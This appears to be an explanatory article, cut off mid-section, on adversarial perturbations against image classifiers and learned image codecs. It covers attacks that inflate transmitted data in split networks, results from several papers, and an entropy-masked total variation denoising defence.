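# Denoising adversarial images before classification in pipelines that compress them

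## Adversarial images and the places where a pipeline compresses them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "agama" or "rock crab". An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The alteration, called the adversarial perturbation, is a small amount added to or subtracted from each pixel value, and it is usually too faint for a person to see. Some defences try to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. They may smooth the image, round its pixel values more coarsely, pass it through a neural network trained to clean pictures, or compress and decompress it. Researchers call such processing purification.

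Compression can serve as the denoising step, but many systems compress their images anyway, to save storage or because a small device has to send them to a more powerful computer. In a system that sends compressed data, an attacker can also try to increase the size of that data instead of changing the label.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Classifiers cope fairly well with faint random noise. An adversarial perturbation can be just as faint and still fool them, because it moves every pixel in a chosen direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, each by the same small amount ε, the score rises by εmn, where n is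 the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by about 2,360m. Under random noise, the changes cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so authors write budgets as fractions of 255. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. In symbols, a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the size of the largest single change. The budget is a rough substitute for "a person would not notice", and other measures of visual similarity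 are possible.

For a deep network the attacker cannot simply read the right directions off the weights. The gradient supplies them. A classifier's loss is the number that its training pushes down, and it is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step in that direction:

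$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, up or down. The attacker then clips the result to the range 0 to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

FGSM is cheap, since it needs only one gradient. But that gradient describes the network at the original image, and once all the values have moved, the slope may be different. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that the single step underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Its update is

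$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image.
- $x^{t}$ is the perturbed image after $t$ steps, and $x^{0}$ is either the original or a random point within the budget.
- $y$ is the correct label.
- $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, which the attacker does not change.
- $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise.
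- $\nabla_{x}$ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, evaluated here at the current image $x^{t}$.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps the direction of each entry of the gradient and drops its size.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, normally smaller than ε.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, here all those within ε.
- $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it.

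With this kind of budget, the projection only clips pixel values. If the budget is 4/255, FGSM moves the earlier pixel value of 120 to 116 or 124 in one step. PGD with steps of 1/255 may move it to 121, then 122, then back to 121 as the other pixels change. If a step would move it to 125, the projection clips it to 124.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, with no codec before the classifier. A codec that rounds its values can spoil the gradients PGD depends on, so PGD is not necessarily as strong against a defended pipeline.

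A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage of attacked images that it labels correctly, for a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker, so a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

### Transform, quantise, code

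A codec consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a string of bits, and a decoder, which turns the bits back into an image. A lossy codec produces a much shorter string, but the decoded image only resembles the original. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026), a review of codecs built from neural networks, describes the scheme that most codecs share, old or new. A transform rewrites the image as a set of numbers that are easier to compress than pixels. A quantiser rounds those numbers. An entropy coder then writes the rounded values as bits, using shorter codes for likelier values. The decoder can undo the entropy coding exactly, but it cannot recover the information lost in rounding.

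JPEG uses a fixed transform and hand-designed rounding tables. Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with neural networks, which are trained jointly with the model that sets the code lengths. Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli developed an early version of this joint training in *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (2016).

Information theory puts a floor under the length of the bit string. Write z for the rounded values, P(z) for their probability and R(z) for the number of bits that the coder spends on them. Then

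$$\mathbb{E}[R(z)] \;\geq\; H(z) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(z)]$$

H(z) is the entropy, and 𝔼 denotes an average over everything the coder may have to encode. A value of probability 1/8 takes −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. On average, good entropy coders use only slightly more than H(z) bits, provided that they have the probabilities.

A learned codec never has the exact probabilities of the values it encodes. It relies on an entropy model, a trained estimate of how probable each rounded value is, and this estimate determines how many bits each value takes. If the entropy model gives a value a probability of 1/1,024, that value takes about 10 bits, however common it really is. The theorem's lower bound also applies only to the average over many images. A single image can take far more bits than the average if the entropy model assigns low probabilities to all its values, and the theorem doesn't rule out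 someone constructing such an image.

Training has to balance the length of the string against the quality of what comes out. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks*, write the loss as distortion plus β times rate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \cdot \left(-\log_2 P(z)\right)$$

The distortion is the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, and the rate is the estimated number of bits. A large β yields short strings and poor reconstructions. Notation varies between papers. Lu and colleagues weight the distortion instead, writing R + λD, so a large λ means more bits. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on codecs used as defences, uses β for the weight on realism (how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images).

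A small change to a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient through a rounding step is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training stalls. The usual remedy is to replace rounding during training with added random noise between −½ and ½, and to round only once training is over. The noise imitates the effect of rounding but lets gradients through. An attacker who wants gradients through a codec faces the same problem and can look for a similar workaround.

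### Three pipelines

In the simplest arrangement, software stores a picture as a JPEG file and a classifier later works on the decoded picture. Wallace (1991), in *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard*, presented the format as a joint effort of two international standards bodies. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, point out that nearly every image classification data set consists of JPEG images, including ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. In their experiment, they perturbed the images, compressed them at JPEG quality 75 and then classified them. The order matters because compression has no effect on a perturbation that an attacker adds after the last compression step.

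A pipeline can also use a codec solely to clean images before classification. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) compress each incoming image, immediately decompress it and pass the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. The whole system computes f(g(x)), where x is the image, g is compression followed by decompression, and f is the classifier. The compressed bit string never leaves the machine, so its length matters only as a sign of how much information the codec has discarded. This approach is convenient because the same codec can be used with any classifier without retraining, but it adds computing time and can remove useful detail.

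The remaining pipeline splits the classifier between a device and a server. A phone or drone may be too weak to run a large network, and sending whole pictures to a server may be too slow. Matsubara, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise called the Entropic Student in *Supervised Compression for Resource-Constrained Edge Computing Systems*. A small first part of the network, the head, runs on the device. It turns the image into a compact set of numbers, then rounds and entropy-codes them. The device sends the bits to the server, which recovers the rounded numbers exactly. A large second part, the tail, then expands them and produces the label. Judging from the paper's comparison with a rival encoder that has 87.8 million parameters, the head has roughly 140,000.

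The server never rebuilds the picture. Matsubara and colleagues train the head to imitate a larger "teacher" network, using the usual rate term and a distortion term that measures how far the decoded numbers are from the teacher's internal features. Training does not reward the codec for keeping anything that doesn't help reproduce those features, even if a person can easily see it. Data size here means the length of the bit stream sent over the network, which Zhang and colleagues report in kilobytes per image. Work on ordinary image codecs more often uses bits per pixel.

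The split also limits where a denoiser can go. A denoiser on the server might still recover the correct label, but the device has already sent the bits by then. Saving bandwidth requires denoising before the head, on the device, where computing power is scarce.

### A wrong label or a larger bit stream

Zhang and colleagues use the same PGD procedure for two different purposes and change only the loss. For an accuracy attack, which they label PGD-Acc, the loss is the classifier's usual one, and raising it pushes the prediction away from the correct label. For a size attack, PGD-E, the loss is the estimated number of bits:

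$$\max_{\delta}\; -\log_2 P\left(H(x+\delta)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

Here H denotes the head, not the entropy, and the subscript p means that the perturbation can be measured in ways other than by its largest single change. The attacker looks for a faint perturbation that makes the head's output as improbable as possible under the entropy model, because improbable values take more bits to encode.

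The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes integrity violations, which make a system produce wrong outputs, from availability breakdowns, which keep users from getting timely service. An accuracy attack is an integrity violation, while a size attack fits better under availability because it slows the connection and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, can also hurt other users who share the bandwidth.

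A size attack can succeed completely while every label stays correct, so an evaluation that reports only accuracy will miss it. The attacker gains nothing from a longer bit string if the codec is used only to clean images, because the pipeline never transmits the string.

### What the attacker knows

The strength of an attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. Räber and colleagues distinguish three levels in *Keep It Real*. A black-box attacker does not know the defence exists and computes the perturbation against the classifier alone. A grey-box attacker knows about the defence and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. A white-box attacker has full access, including gradients through the defence and classifier together. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test and can use either grey-box or white-box access.

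These levels go back to Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which distinguishes zero, limited and perfect knowledge. The middle levels correspond only loosely, because Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defenders trained their detector but has no access to the trained detector, while the grey-box attacker of *Keep It Real* can feed the detector as many images as needed.

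"Black-box" means different things in different papers. In the security literature it normally describes an attacker who is ignorant of the whole system. NIST, for example, describes a black-box attacker as having minimal knowledge and at most the ability to submit queries. In *Keep It Real*, the black-box attacker may have the classifier's gradients and lacks only the defence. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) calls that same attacker "grey-box". In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, the term means only that the attack did not pass gradients through the codec. Read literally, that would include an attacker who knows all about the codec and runs every image through it, but skips it when computing gradients. In *SoK*, a systematic survey of attacker knowledge, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) complain that the field has never properly formalised the matter and that its threat models are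 hard to compare. Comparing "black-box" robust accuracies across papers therefore requires checking what each attacker could do.

NIST justifies white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case. They also make practical sense for codecs, because JPEG is a public standard and anyone can download trained weights for several learned codecs. A defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of the codec therefore depends on a secret that is hard to keep. Even in a white-box test, a defence can appear robust merely because its gradients are useless to the attacker, a failure known as gradient masking.

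### Why people expected compression to help

Compression might defend against adversarial images because a lossy codec saves bits by discarding detail that viewers do not notice. A small adversarial perturbation is this kind of detail, so the codec may discard it and leave the object intact.

Dziugaite and colleagues explained the idea geometrically. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a classifier trains only on them. Training barely constrains how the classifier behaves on other images, and they supposed that adversarial images are among these. Nobody can specify the set of natural photographs, but the photographs in the usual data sets all belong to a larger set that is easy to reach, the images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation almost certainly pushes an image out of this larger set, and compressing the image again brings it back. Recompression removes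 the perturbation if it points straight out of the set.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". A perturbation that runs partly along the set of JPEG images will partly survive, and an attacker who knows the codec can search for one that does. The simple version of the argument has the same gap, because no codec discards everything that viewers overlook, and at high quality settings a codec keeps much of it. Removing too much is also a risk. Räber and colleagues note in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* that blurring an image or adding noise to it can remove information the classifier needs, and can make the image unlike any it was trained on. A codec that compresses hard enough may do the same.

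The head of a split network might learn to ignore perturbations along with other irrelevant detail, because its training penalises every bit that does not help the task. Matsubara and colleagues note that their loss resembles the variational information bottleneck, a method its inventors designed for robustness to adversarial examples rather than for compression. But the training images carry no perturbations, so the head may still pass on part of the perturbation in an attacked image, and the device then has to use bits to send it.

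## Perturbations that enlarge the transmitted data

A size attack on a split network uses PGD to maximize the estimated number of bits instead of the classifier's loss. At each step, the attacker passes the image through the head, adds up the bits that the entropy model would assign to the output, and moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the total.

The true length of the bit string has no usable gradient, so the attacker works with an estimate of it. The attacker loses little by doing this because the estimate is nearly equal to the true length. Training a learned codec requires a differentiable measure of file size, and an attacker can reuse that measure with the sign reversed.

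The attack also needs less than an accuracy attack. The estimate depends only on the head and the entropy model, so the attacker doesn't need the correct label or the tail on the server. Someone who extracted the software from one phone would have everything the attack requires.

### How much the data grows

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-101 and the more accurate RegNetY-6.4GF. They replaced each classifier's early layers with a small head of the kind Matsubara and colleagues designed, and tried two entropy models. The simpler one, the factorised prior, applies the same probability distributions, learned during training, to every image. The mean-scale hyperprior adapts the distributions to each image. The device sends a little side information, from which both device and server predict a mean and a spread for each value. Better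 predictions give shorter codes, so clean images average 11.65 KB with the factorised prior and 9.62 KB with the hyperprior.

For ResNet-50 with the hyperprior, the size attack had these effects:

| Budget ε | Data size | Increase over clean images | Accuracy under the size attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12.35 KB | 28% | 73.3% |
| 4/255 | 14.11 KB | 47% | 71.3% |
| 8/255 | 16.15 KB | 68% | 65.6% |
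| 16/255 | 18.79 KB | 95% | 52.1% |

The smallest perturbations add the most data per unit of perturbation budget. The first 2/255 adds 2.73 KB, while going from 8/255 to 16/255 adds only 2.64 KB. The spread around the average also narrows, from 1.70 KB for clean images to 0.38 KB at 4/255. If that is the spread between images, the attack removes most of the saving that the codec normally makes on simple images.

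### Bits and labels depend on different features

At ε = 4/255, accuracy attacks lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points on average across the three classifiers. They increased the data size by only 7% compared with random noise of the same strength. Size attacks increased the data size by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, both compared with random noise.

Random noise is a sensible baseline, but it gives smaller increases than the table, which compares attacked images with clean ones. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues report a 47% increase for the hyperprior, while the increase in the table is 68% for the same attack. The two figures agree if the 47% is relative to random noise and the noise alone adds about 14%.

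The separation weakens at larger budgets. Under the size attack, accuracy is 21 points lower at 16/255 than at 2/255, though random noise that strong would also reduce accuracy somewhat. Neither entropy model is safer overall. At 8/255, the factorised prior's data grew by only 22%, less than half the hyperprior's increase, but accuracy attacks lowered its accuracy by 72 points, compared with 57 for the hyperprior.

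Ordinary image damage shows even more clearly that a picture the classifier gets wrong may take either very little or a great deal of data to send. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures artificially damaged at five levels of severity. At the highest level, shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) enlarged the data by 65%. Defocus blur shrank it by 53% and low contrast by 67%, while snow changed it by 4%. All four lowered accuracy substantially.

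Shot noise at that level enlarges the data about as much as the size attack does at 8/255, but unlike the attack, the noise is visible to anyone.

Milder damage changes the amount of data in the same direction for both entropy models, but by a larger percentage for the hyperprior. At the lowest severity, Gaussian noise added 13% to the factorised prior's data and 24% to the hyperprior's, while motion blur removed 10% and 18%. The hyperprior's advantage therefore shrinks under noise, from 2.03 KB saved per image on clean pictures to 1.23 KB under Gaussian noise and 0.84 KB under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

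Zhang and colleagues conclude that the entropy model is sensitive to high frequencies, meaning changes in brightness over a few pixels. Noise adds such changes and blur removes them. Low contrast fits this account less neatly, since it shrinks coarse differences as much as fine ones. Total variation covers all three cases. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{p \sim q} |x_p - x_q|$$

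Here p ∼ q means that pixels p and q are horizontally or vertically adjacent, and each pair counts once. Halving an image's contrast halves its total variation, even though the edges stay in place.

### Where the extra bits go

To see which parts of an image use the most bits, Zhang and colleagues first compared two maps, one of the total variation in each small patch and one of the bits that the entropy model assigns to each region. The maps look very similar, with high values along edges and in textured areas. The evidence is a few side-by-side pictures, but it agrees with the corruption results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small head. The early layers of a network mostly respond to edges and textures, and the layers that respond to whole objects sit on the server.

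The second map subtracts the bits in an image under an accuracy attack from the bits in the same image under a size attack. The size attack produces more bits in the background and fewer on the object than the accuracy attack does. Because the map compares the two attacks with each other, it doesn't show exactly where the size attack adds bits to a clean image. The result still makes sense, because the accuracy attack has to change the object, which the label depends on, while the size attack can use any region where bits are easy to add.

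The same perturbation can add far more bits in a plain background than on a textured object. The hyperprior predicts a bell curve for each value, and the probability of a whole number is the area under the curve within ½ of it. Suppose a value in a plain stretch of sky has a predicted mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The value 0 then has a probability of about 0.988 and takes 0.02 bits. If a perturbation moves the value to 1, the probability falls to about 0.006 and the value takes 7.3 bits, about 400 times as many. On a textured object, the predicted standard deviation might be 2. The value 0 then takes 2.3 bits and the value 1 takes 2.5, so the same shift adds only about 0.2 bits.

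The calculation holds the predicted curve fixed. In a real attack, the perturbation also changes the side information, and therefore the prediction. An attacker can enlarge the transmitted data by changing the values, making the prediction less accurate, or both.

From the two maps, Zhang and colleagues derived a denoiser that smooths the background and spares the object.

### Attacks on full image codecs

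Codecs that rebuild the whole picture have the same weakness, and some have it far worse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, attacked six learned codecs at six quality settings each, using 24 photographs from the Kodak collection. Their budget limits the root-mean-square change over the image to 7/255, so single pixels can change by more than that, and it is not directly comparable with ε. The white-box attacker follows the gradient of the codec's own bit estimate. The black-box attacker can query the codec but has no gradients, and computes perturbations on substitute networks instead. The ranges below run across the quality settings, with the most successful substitute at each one:

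| Codec | White-box growth | Black-box growth |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised prior | 1.6 to 2.5 times | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Hyperprior predicting spread only | 4.0 to 6.6 times | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hyperprior predicting mean and spread | 3.5 to 32.7 times | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hyperprior with context model | 17.1 to 56.3 times | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| The same with residual blocks | 6.0 to 30.1 times | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
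| The same with residual blocks and attention | 2.8 to 8.6 times | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| JPEG | – | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

The largest relative increase was 56-fold, from 0.111 bits per pixel for clean images to 6.2 for attacked ones. It occurred at the lowest quality setting of the codec that combines the hyperprior with a context model, which predicts each value from neighbours the decoder already has. In absolute terms, the worst case was a hyperprior codec that went from 0.66 to 21.7 bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bits per pixel, so the codec was saving only about 10%.

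Random noise under the same budget enlarged the data much less. It added at most 1.5% at the lowest quality and between 12% and 38% at the highest. The increase at the highest quality is more than the "little" change that Liu and colleagues describe, but still far below the white-box results.

Codecs with more accurate entropy models were generally easier to inflate. A likely reason is that accurate models make narrow predictions, and a value outside a narrow prediction takes many bits to encode. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the attack relies on the model's estimate, so a poor estimate misguides the attacker. That is hard to accept because the coder uses the same probabilities to set the code lengths, which makes the estimate a good guide to file size however badly the model describes images in general.

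In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of the entropy model's input from the attacked image with the corresponding parts from the clean image and measured how the bit rate changed. They identified the hyperprior as a major source of the increase in bit rate caused by the attack. They also found that an attacker benefits from knowing the compression setting, because adversarial images designed for one setting were noticeably less effective at others.

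Going back to the factorised prior would limit how much a perturbation can enlarge the data, but every clean image would need more bits for the same quality. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, an early factorised codec needs about 68% more bits than a common reference codec for the same quality, and an early hyperprior codec needs about 30% more.

Liu and colleagues propose attention modules, which let a network weight some features more heavily than others, to gain robustness without that drawback. Attention did help the residual codec, cutting the data growth from 30.1 to 5.5 times at one setting. The evidence for their own design, a factorised codec with attention, is weaker. In the white-box test, its data grew by a slightly larger factor than the plain factorised codec's at every quality setting. Its attacked files were a little smaller than the plain codec's, but so were its clean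 files.

The black-box results suggest that JPEG files grow less under attack than those of most learned codecs, except the factorised prior. If anything, the test put JPEG at a disadvantage, because the substitute networks imitate its transform and its rounding tables. But Liu and colleagues made no white-box attack on JPEG, so its growth of 1.5 times can't be fairly compared with the 56 times of a learned codec, which came from a different attacker.

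### Size as a side effect, and a first remedy

JPEG AI is the first international image compression standard built on neural networks. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) compared it with other learned codecs and found that files grew even when the attack was meant only to damage the reconstructed picture. They attribute this to the noisier structure of attacked images.

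In *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from largely the same group, the effect of attacks on picture quality on the bit rate varied widely between codecs. JPEG AI's data grew by between 0.006 and 0.55 bits per pixel, with the largest increases at its highest rates. The output of one version of the QRes-VAE codec grew by 16 bits per pixel, while the output of six other codec versions shrank very slightly.

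Codecs ranked differently under attacks on bit rate than under attacks on picture quality. The MBT-2018 family, which includes the context-model design that gave *MALICE* its record, was among the most resistant to quality attacks but the most vulnerable to bit-rate attacks. The separation that Zhang and colleagues found between labels and bits therefore has a counterpart in full codecs, and a test of picture quality is little help in judging the risk to bandwidth.

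Cleaning the image before compression does not always help. Bychkov and colleagues found that trained purifiers can introduce artefacts that sometimes raise the bit rate.

*Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) defends a codec with the attacker's own method, gradient steps on the pixels. Before compressing an image, the defender takes one step in the direction that lowers both the estimated bits and the reconstruction error. This is possible because a codec's correct output is the input itself, whereas a classifier's defender doesn't know the correct label and so has no comparable target.

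Without the defence, 400 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 raised the average across five learned codecs to 17.97 estimated bits per pixel. With the defence, the average was between 11.6 and 11.8 against attackers who took the refinement into account. Much of that improvement came from one codec, DCAE, which dropped from 14.3 to between 1.1 and 1.3. The other four fell on average from about 19 to between 14 and 15. All the clean settings in *MALICE* needed less than 1 bit per pixel.

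Refinement would be awkward on a split network's device, because the device would have to compute gradients for every image it sends. Nobody appears to have tried it there, or to have published a new size attack on split networks in 2025 or 2026. Recent security research on these systems includes privacy work such as *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much the transmitted features reveal about the original image.

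It is unclear why attacks seem to enlarge the data sent by split networks so much less than the files produced by full codecs. The head's small size may help, since Bychkov and colleagues found that smaller codecs resist attacks better, although they measured damage to picture quality rather than file size. The head's output is also fairly large for clean images. At 9.62 KB, it uses about 1.5 bits per pixel if the ImageNet pictures have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves less room for large ratios. The attacks also differed in their budgets and possibly in how thoroughly they searched. The near-doubling that Zhang and colleagues measured at 16/255 is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a stronger attack might enlarge the data further.

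## Total variation denoising that spares the object

A size attack enlarges the transmitted data by adding fine detail to the picture, and plain backgrounds seem to be the easiest place to add it. Smoothing the picture on the device, before the head compresses it, can remove this detail, but it also removes detail that the classifier needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the background strongly and the object weakly, using a mask from the entropy model. They use total variation denoising, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed in 1992 for ordinary noise.

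### One step of smoothing

Total variation, TV(x), adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a photograph of a clear sky and high for a photograph of gravel. Minimising total variation alone would turn any picture into a flat grey rectangle, so the denoiser must also stay close to the picture it received:

$$\min_{x}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot TV(x)$$

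Here x′ is the received image and x is the cleaned one. The first term penalizes the squared change to each pixel. The factor λ weights the total variation, so a larger λ gives a smoother image.

Total variation denoising preserves edges better than a blur does. A rise in pixel value from 10 to 80 adds 70 to the total variation whether it takes one pixel or ten, so spreading a sharp edge over several pixels doesn't lower the total. The method preserves fur and grass less well because they consist of many small rises and falls, each of which counts in full.

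The absolute value has a corner at zero, which means that total variation has no gradient where two neighbours are equal. Zhang and colleagues use a subgradient instead. It equals the gradient wherever there is one and takes some permissible slope (in practice usually zero) at the corner. They then repeat the step

$$x^{i+1} = x^{i} - \alpha \cdot \left((x^{i} - x') + \lambda \cdot g(x^{i})\right)$$

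where i counts steps, α is the step size and g is the subgradient of total variation. For a single pixel, g is just the number of darker neighbours minus the number of brighter ones. A pixel brighter than all its neighbours goes down, a pixel darker than all of them goes up, and a pixel on a steady slope stays put.

Take a row of four pixels with the values 10, 14, 10 and 80. The 14 could be noise, and the 80 could be the edge of a bright object. At the first step the cleaned image still equals the received one, so the term (x − x′) is zero. With αλ = 1, every pixel then moves by exactly −g:

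| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received row | 10 | 14 | 10 | 80 | 78 |
| Subgradient g | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | – |
| After one step | 11 | 12 | 12 | 79 | 68 |
| After one step with a mask of 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 11 | 12 | 10.2 | 79.9 | 72.5 |

Without a mask, the drop from the second pixel to the third disappears, while the edge on the right only shrinks from 70 to 67. The mask in the last line multiplies the change in each pixel's value. This keeps the edge at 69.7 but leaves a drop of 1.8 beside it.

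### An earlier defence that drops half the pixels

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, had already used total variation against accuracy attacks. Their version begins by throwing pixels away. The defender tosses a coin for every pixel, keeps about half of them, and looks for the smoothest image that agrees with the ones that remain:

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert X \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot TV_2(z)$$

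X is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, x is the received image and z is the rebuilt one. (The paper's formula has 1 − X in place of X, which doesn't match its description, but this makes no difference when each pixel is equally likely to be kept or dropped.) TV₂ is a variant of total variation that uses the Euclidean length of the difference between each pair of adjacent rows and each pair of adjacent columns. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The dropped pixels get their values from the smoothing alone, and an attacker cannot know in advance which pixels will be dropped.

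In most of the tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues call this attacker "gray-box", but it would count as black-box under the definitions in *Keep It Real*.

Without a defence, the ResNet-50 classifier labelled about 76% of clean images correctly. Four attacks fooled it almost every time, although FGSM succeeded only 80% to 90% of the time. When Guo and colleagues smoothed the attacked images before classification, the network labelled 30% to 40% of them correctly. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops of each image instead gave 40% to 60% accuracy. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping worked better partly because the network had seen crops in training but not smoothed images.

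Retraining the network on smoothed images helped a great deal against the old perturbations. The attacker was then given the retrained network, but still not the transformation. With the defence, accuracy on clean images was 66.3%. Robust accuracy was 31.4% against FGSM, 41.0% against its iterative version, 44.7% against DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) and 48.4% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. On average, the Euclidean length of a perturbation was 6% of the image's.

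FGSM did the most damage, although it takes a single step and is normally the weakest of the four attacks. The other attacks may have fitted their perturbations more closely to a network without smoothing, so that smoothing made them less effective. If so, the results tell us little about how the defence would perform against an attacker who accounts for the smoothing. Guo and colleagues expected such an attacker to struggle because the defence is random and hard to differentiate, but later attacks overcame both obstacles.

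Guo and colleagues' example pictures already show the idea behind the mask. Smoothing nearly removes the perturbation in the plain background, but it alters the picture itself in textured regions. They expected these changes to do limited harm because they weren't designed to mislead the classifier. But clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points even after retraining, although losing half the pixels must account for some of that drop.

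### A mask from the entropy model

Zhang and colleagues drop no pixels and use no randomness. They multiply each step by a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

$$x^{i+1} = x^{i} - \alpha \cdot m \cdot \left((x^{i} - x') + \lambda \cdot g(x^{i})\right)$$

The mask is the probability the entropy model assigns to the head's output, interpolated to the image size. Values with low probability take many bits, and objects tend to take many bits, so pixels on the object get a mask close to 0 and barely change. Pixels in a plain background get a mask close to 1 and take nearly full steps.

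This is practical for a split network because the device already has to run the entropy model to encode its data, so it needs no extra network to find the object. It does have to run the head twice, once to get the mask and once to compress the cleaned picture. The smoothing steps take little computation by comparison, because they only compare neighbouring pixels and need no gradients through a network. Zhang and colleagues report no timings.

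It is less clear that the mask finds objects. The entropy model does not identify the object, and the paper's own maps show that it assigns more bits where total variation is high, as it is in any textured region. In a photograph of a smooth white cup on a patterned tablecloth, most of the bits would go to the tablecloth, so the mask would protect the tablecloth and smooth the cup. The method works as intended when a textured object stands before a plain background, as in many photographs of animals.

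### The mask slows the smoothing but does not limit it

The mask multiplies the whole update, including the term that pulls the image back towards the received one. The iteration stops changing the image when the expression in the brackets is zero, and multiplying that expression by a positive number doesn't change where it is zero. The masked and unmasked versions therefore approach the same final image, but the masked version does so more slowly on the object.

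The row of four pixels shows this. If α and λ are both 1, the unmasked step happens to land exactly on the minimum (11, 12, 12, 79). With the mask, the first two pixels also reach their final values after one step, but the third rises slowly, to 10.2 after one step, 10.38 after two, 11.3 after ten and 11.99 after fifty. By then the fourth pixel has fallen to 79.01, and the mask's protection is gone.

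The denoising thus spares the object only if the iteration stops early. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of steps, λ or α. The defence script in the paper's accompanying repository, Restuccia-Group's *EntropyR*, has command-line options for the attack's type and budget but none for these three settings.

Knowing the product αλ would not be enough to predict the denoiser's output. With λ = 10 and α = 0.1, the first unmasked step on the example row is the same as before, but the minimum is about 14.7, 14.7, 14.7, 70. The edge shrinks by 15 of its 70 units, compared with 3 at λ = 1. A reader of the paper can't tell whether the denoiser stops after slight smoothing or runs until it has flattened much of the texture.

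Applying the mask only to the smoothing term, λg, would fix the problem, because the pull towards the received image would keep its full strength everywhere. With α and λ both 1, the example row would then settle at 11, 12, 10.2, 79.9.

### The attacker can change the mask

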